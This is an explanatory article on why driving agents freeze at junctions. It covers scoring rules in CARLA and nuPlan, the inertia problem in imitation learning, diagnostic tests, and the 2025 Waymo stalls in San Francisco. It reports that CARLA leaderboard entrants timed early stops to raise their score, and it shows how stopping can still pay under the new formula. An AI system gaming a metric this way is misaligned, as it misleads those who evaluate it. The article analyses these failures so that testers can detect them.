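At the roundabout, A2C had the lowest collision rate but froze in almost half of its episodes. Adding attention to DQN was a clear improvement, because it cut the freezing rate from 51.3% to 3.3% and also slightly reduced collisions.

At the junction, collisions fell by 42 percentage points, while arrivals rose by only 23 points and freezing rose by 19. Cao and Yun observed that other cars sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the way. The agent without attention drove into the wrecks, while the agent with attention stopped and waited until time ran out. Stopping was the right choice there, but they did not count these episodes, so it is unclear how much of the extra freezing was justified. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting episodes with a blocked route separately.

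The freezing rate also includes cars that leave too late. In one of the paper's roundabout examples, the DQN car waits while it seems safe to enter, then moves off shortly before the episode ends. Doubling the time limit would turn some of these episodes into arrivals or crashes, but a car that never moves off would still count as frozen.

These agents are weak by current standards, so the figures are more useful for showing how to read the three rates than for predicting how attention would affect a modern agent.

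### How CARLA scores a stopped car

Many driving papers report a single benchmark score instead of the three rates. The current rules for the CARLA simulator's public ranking, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, define the driving score for a route as

R / (1 + Σ c·n)

where R is the percentage of the route completed, n is the number of infractions of each kind, and c is the weight for that kind. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light.

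A car that never leaves the start scores 0. If a car takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time, the software records it as blocked and ends the route, but the car keeps its score for the distance covered, with no separate deduction for being blocked. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic carries a penalty of up to 0.4, but the penalty applies only when the car completes another quarter of the route, so a parked car avoids it.

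Before March 2025, stopping partway could raise a car's score. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.6. Suppose a car would hit four vehicles spread evenly along the route. Finishing would earn 100 × 0.6⁴, or 13 points, but stopping halfway, after two collisions, would earn 50 × 0.6², or 18. CARLA reports that entrants had worked this out and were choosing the best moment to stop. Under the new formula, the same car earns 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping halfway.

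According to CARLA, the change means that stopping early is no longer a valid strategy. That is true if infractions come at a steady rate, but not if most of them would come later in the route. A car that is halfway along with no infractions has 50 points. If it would hit two vehicles in the second half, it would finish with only 42, so it scores higher by stopping.

A driving score can also hide how often a car gets stuck. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, in which agents became blocked in 17% of CARLA scenarios, compared two network designs. On one set of routes, the Deep Sets network completed 52% of the distance and became blocked 0.73 times per kilometre. The Transformer network completed 80% and became blocked 0.30 times per kilometre. Yet the Deep Sets network had the higher driving score, 27 to 17, partly because a car that stops early has less road on which to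 break rules. (It also took more wrong turns, which end a route too.)

The blocked count also combines the standoffs with oncoming cars and the halts in tight turns, so the researchers had to review individual scenarios to tell them apart. They had set every penalty weight to the highest value used in training, which should produce the most cautious driving the network had learned. The network takes these weights as an input, so rerunning it with a lower collision weight could show, without retraining, whether the penalty contributed to the stopping.

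### nuPlan's progress and at-fault rules

nuPlan compares the car's progress with that of the human driver in the recording. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a car that covers less than 20% of the human's distance scores zero for the whole scene. *LLM-Assist* (2024) lists other reasons for a zero, including an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and leaving the drivable area.

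The minimum-progress rule catches a parked car but can miss one that creeps forward. A car that passes this and the other checks receives a weighted average of four measures: time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that covers 21% of the human driver's distance and is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 5 × 0.21 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 75 out of 100, while one that covers 19% scores 0.

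*nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with reactive traffic, adds two measures. One is a success rate that counts scenes with a score above zero, so the creeping car would still pass. The other counts only scenes in which every core measure, including efficiency, is above 0.5, so the creeping car should fail.

nuPlan penalises only collisions that are the tested car's fault. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, spell out a version of the rule for their own benchmark, BehaviorBench:

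| Contact with another vehicle | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is moving at less than 0.1 m/s | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| The tested car closes in on a vehicle ahead | Yes |
| The other vehicle hits it from behind | Only during a lane change |
| The contact is side-on | Only during a lane change |

(Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts as the tested car's fault.)

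The rule makes sense for log replay, where a recorded vehicle will drive into anything in its way. But it also excuses a car that pulls into a junction, brakes across a lane and gets hit. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark, likewise treats the tested car as not at fault for any contact that happens while it is stopped.

BehaviorBench's side-on rule creates a second problem at junctions. If a car pulls out without a gap and a vehicle on the main road hits its side, the car isn't at fault under the rule as written, because it isn't changing lanes. nuPlan's original rule does count side-on contact against a car that is inside an intersection. For a crossing task, a tester should therefore report all collisions alongside the at-fault ones, and count separately the cases in which the car had stopped inside the junction.

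### How the other traffic changes the verdict

If the same car stops halfway across a junction in two simulators, one with log replay and one with reactive traffic, its arrival rate falls in both. In log replay, the next vehicle hits it, so the total collision rate rises but the at-fault rate doesn't. In reactive traffic, the other vehicles brake, so neither collision rate changes.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the same driving agents in eight kinds of traffic, using 1,000 highly interactive scenes, to measure how much the traffic affects their scores. A scene scores zero unless the car reaches its goal, stays on the road and causes no collision. PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scored 34.0 among aggressive drivers but 16.5 among cautious ones, because cars that yielded got in its way. A self-play PPO agent scored 59.5 among PPO-trained cars and 38.8 in log replay,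 where it caused the most collisions.

The choice of scenes also affects the score. PDM scored 92.1 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, most of which involve routine driving. A planner can therefore score very well on a common benchmark even if it struggles to negotiate with other drivers.

The same experiments suggest that hesitation can make a car less safe. Distelzweig and colleagues ran one network in aggressive, normal and cautious styles among rule-based traffic that reacted to it. The aggressive style collided most often, and the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers attribute the cautious style's extra collisions to hesitation in dense traffic, which can create unsafe situations.

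### A network that copies its own standstill

A car may also stay still for reasons other than the reward and the training process. Its perception may be faulty, so that it detects a vehicle that isn't there, or it may have learned to stay still by copying human drivers.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this last failure the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks to imitate an expert driver in CARLA from camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. In recordings of good driving, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. For example, a 30-second wait at a red light gives 300 frames at 10 frames per second, and the driver sets off in only one of them. A network that never accelerates from a standstill would be right in 99.7% of those frames. The trained network learns to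 associate low speed with not accelerating, instead of learning that the red light is the reason to wait, so once the car stops, its low speed leads the network to keep it stopped.

This failure involves no reward, so changing a collision penalty cannot fix it. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed as well. This encourages the network to use visual cues, such as a clear road or a traffic light, and to rely less on the measured speed input.

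*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts an inertia failure when the car has been still for 8 seconds before time runs out. It reports that traffic can help a stalled car restart, for example when the vehicle ahead pulls away. A car trained by imitation may therefore do worse on an empty road than in traffic, whereas a car that learned to stop because of collision penalties should do better on the empty road.

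### Five tests, in order

The tests below start with the easiest to run. In each, the tester should run the policy twice, once sampling actions according to their probabilities and once always taking the most probable action, because the results can differ.

The tester begins with an empty road. If the car crosses, it can drive, and something about traffic makes it stop. If it stays stopped, the risk of hitting another vehicle can't justify waiting. The tester can then replace the car's sensor output with the true positions of everything around it. If the car now goes, the fault lies in perception. An empty road would also separate the standoff in the Tartu study from the halt in a tight turn, because only the standoff needs another car. However, an empty road may be unfamiliar to an agent trained only in heavy traffic.

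The tester next lets a single vehicle pass, with nothing behind it for 30 seconds. If the car goes, the tester shortens the gap until the car stays stopped. A car that needs 12 seconds is overcautious but not stuck, even if it rarely finds such a gap in busy traffic. If the car never goes in 100 trials, its true chance of going could still be as high as 3%.

The tester should also check how far the car can see. A view of 90 metres covers only 6.5 seconds of traffic at 50 km/h, so the car cannot tell a 7-second gap from a 30-second one. If crossing takes longer than 6.5 seconds, refusing to cross may be reasonable given what the car can see.

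For the forced start, the tester waits for a large gap, overrides the controls until the car is moving at about 3 m/s, and then returns control to the agent. If the car completes the crossing, the agent can cross but does not start from a standstill, which suggests a problem with training or inertia. To check for inertia, the tester can leave the car stationary and feed the network a false speed of 3 m/s. If the car then accelerates, the speed reading was keeping it stopped.

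Forced starts also give a crash rate for an agent that never tries to cross. If the agent crashes in 2% of 1,000 forced starts and the break-even collision probability is 9.1%, crossing would earn more reward on average than staying, and training has left the agent stuck. If it crashes in 20%, staying is the better choice at its current skill level. The tester can check whether the reward is also at fault by using it to score a hand-written rule, as in the Challenge scenario.

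The fourth test compares the agent's estimated values of going and staying with the returns it actually gets. A DQN agent estimates a value for every action, but PPO normally estimates only the value of the current situation. For PPO, the tester must therefore compare the estimate at the line with the estimate just after a forced start, adding any reward received in between. The forced start should last a second or two, because an agent that makes several decisions per second changes little with a single step of acceleration.

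Suppose standing still gives a return of −1 and the network estimates a return of −2 for going. If the tester forces the car to go and the return averages 0.5, the estimate is too pessimistic and the problem is in training. If the return averages −2, the estimate is right for the agent's current skill. If the network's estimate is higher for going than for standing still but the car still stays, the tester should look for a shield or controller that overrides the policy, or for a PPO policy whose probability of going has fallen almost to zero.

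Retraining with a smaller collision penalty comes last because it takes the most compute. If the new agent crosses, the penalty affected the behaviour, but either training failed or the original reward favoured stopping. To tell which, the tester has to score the new agent under the original penalty.

Suppose arriving earns 1, standing still earns 0, and the tester trains a new agent with the collision penalty cut from 100 to 2. If the new agent crashes in 0.5% of attempts, it would earn about 0.5 per attempt under the original penalty. Crossing was therefore better than stopping, and the original training failed to find it. If the new agent crashes in 3% of attempts, it would lose about 2 per attempt under the original penalty. The tester should then raise the penalty gradually and see whether the crash rate falls below the break-even rate of 1.0%. If the rate stays above that despite further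 training and several random starting points, the original reward probably favours stopping for any driver this system can produce.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stays on an empty road, but goes when given true positions | Perception |
| Stays on an empty road, but goes when traffic moves or the speed reading is false | Imitation |
| Refuses every gap, although forced starts earn more than standing still | Training |
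| No driver, including a retrained one, earns more than standing still | Reward |
| Stays even after retraining with no collision penalty | Another reward term, a shield, perception or imitation |
| Goes in large gaps and refuses small ones | Caution, which may be excessive |

### Robotaxis stopped in San Francisco

Driverless cars on public roads can also stop and block traffic for reasons unrelated to a learned reward. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to the Cyprus Mail report *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

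Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

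Later reports largely support this account. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections and says about 70 people at a time assist Waymo's global fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. CBS News adds that the cars lost contact with their base when mobile service failed, which Waymo's explanation does not mention. The two problems could have occurred together, and either would leave a car without an answer.

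A staff shortage can quickly produce long waits. If each request took one person a minute, 70 people could handle 70 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrived every minute, 300 would be waiting after ten minutes, and the newest would wait more than four minutes. The cars would stand still for longer even though their driving policy had not changed.

None of these accounts connects the stalls to a learned reward or a collision penalty. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when unsure. He said the stalls did not appear to be a software failure in the cars and called them an "operational management failure". A learned component might influence when a Waymo car asks for help, but nothing in the accounts shows this. The 7,000 crossings also rule out a policy of never crossing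 at dark signals.

The freezing rate that day is unknown. In January 2026, Waymo told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did not say how many cars had stalled. The rate cannot be calculated from the 63 reported cases, because they may not include every stall.

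Some of the cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car independently. Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies.
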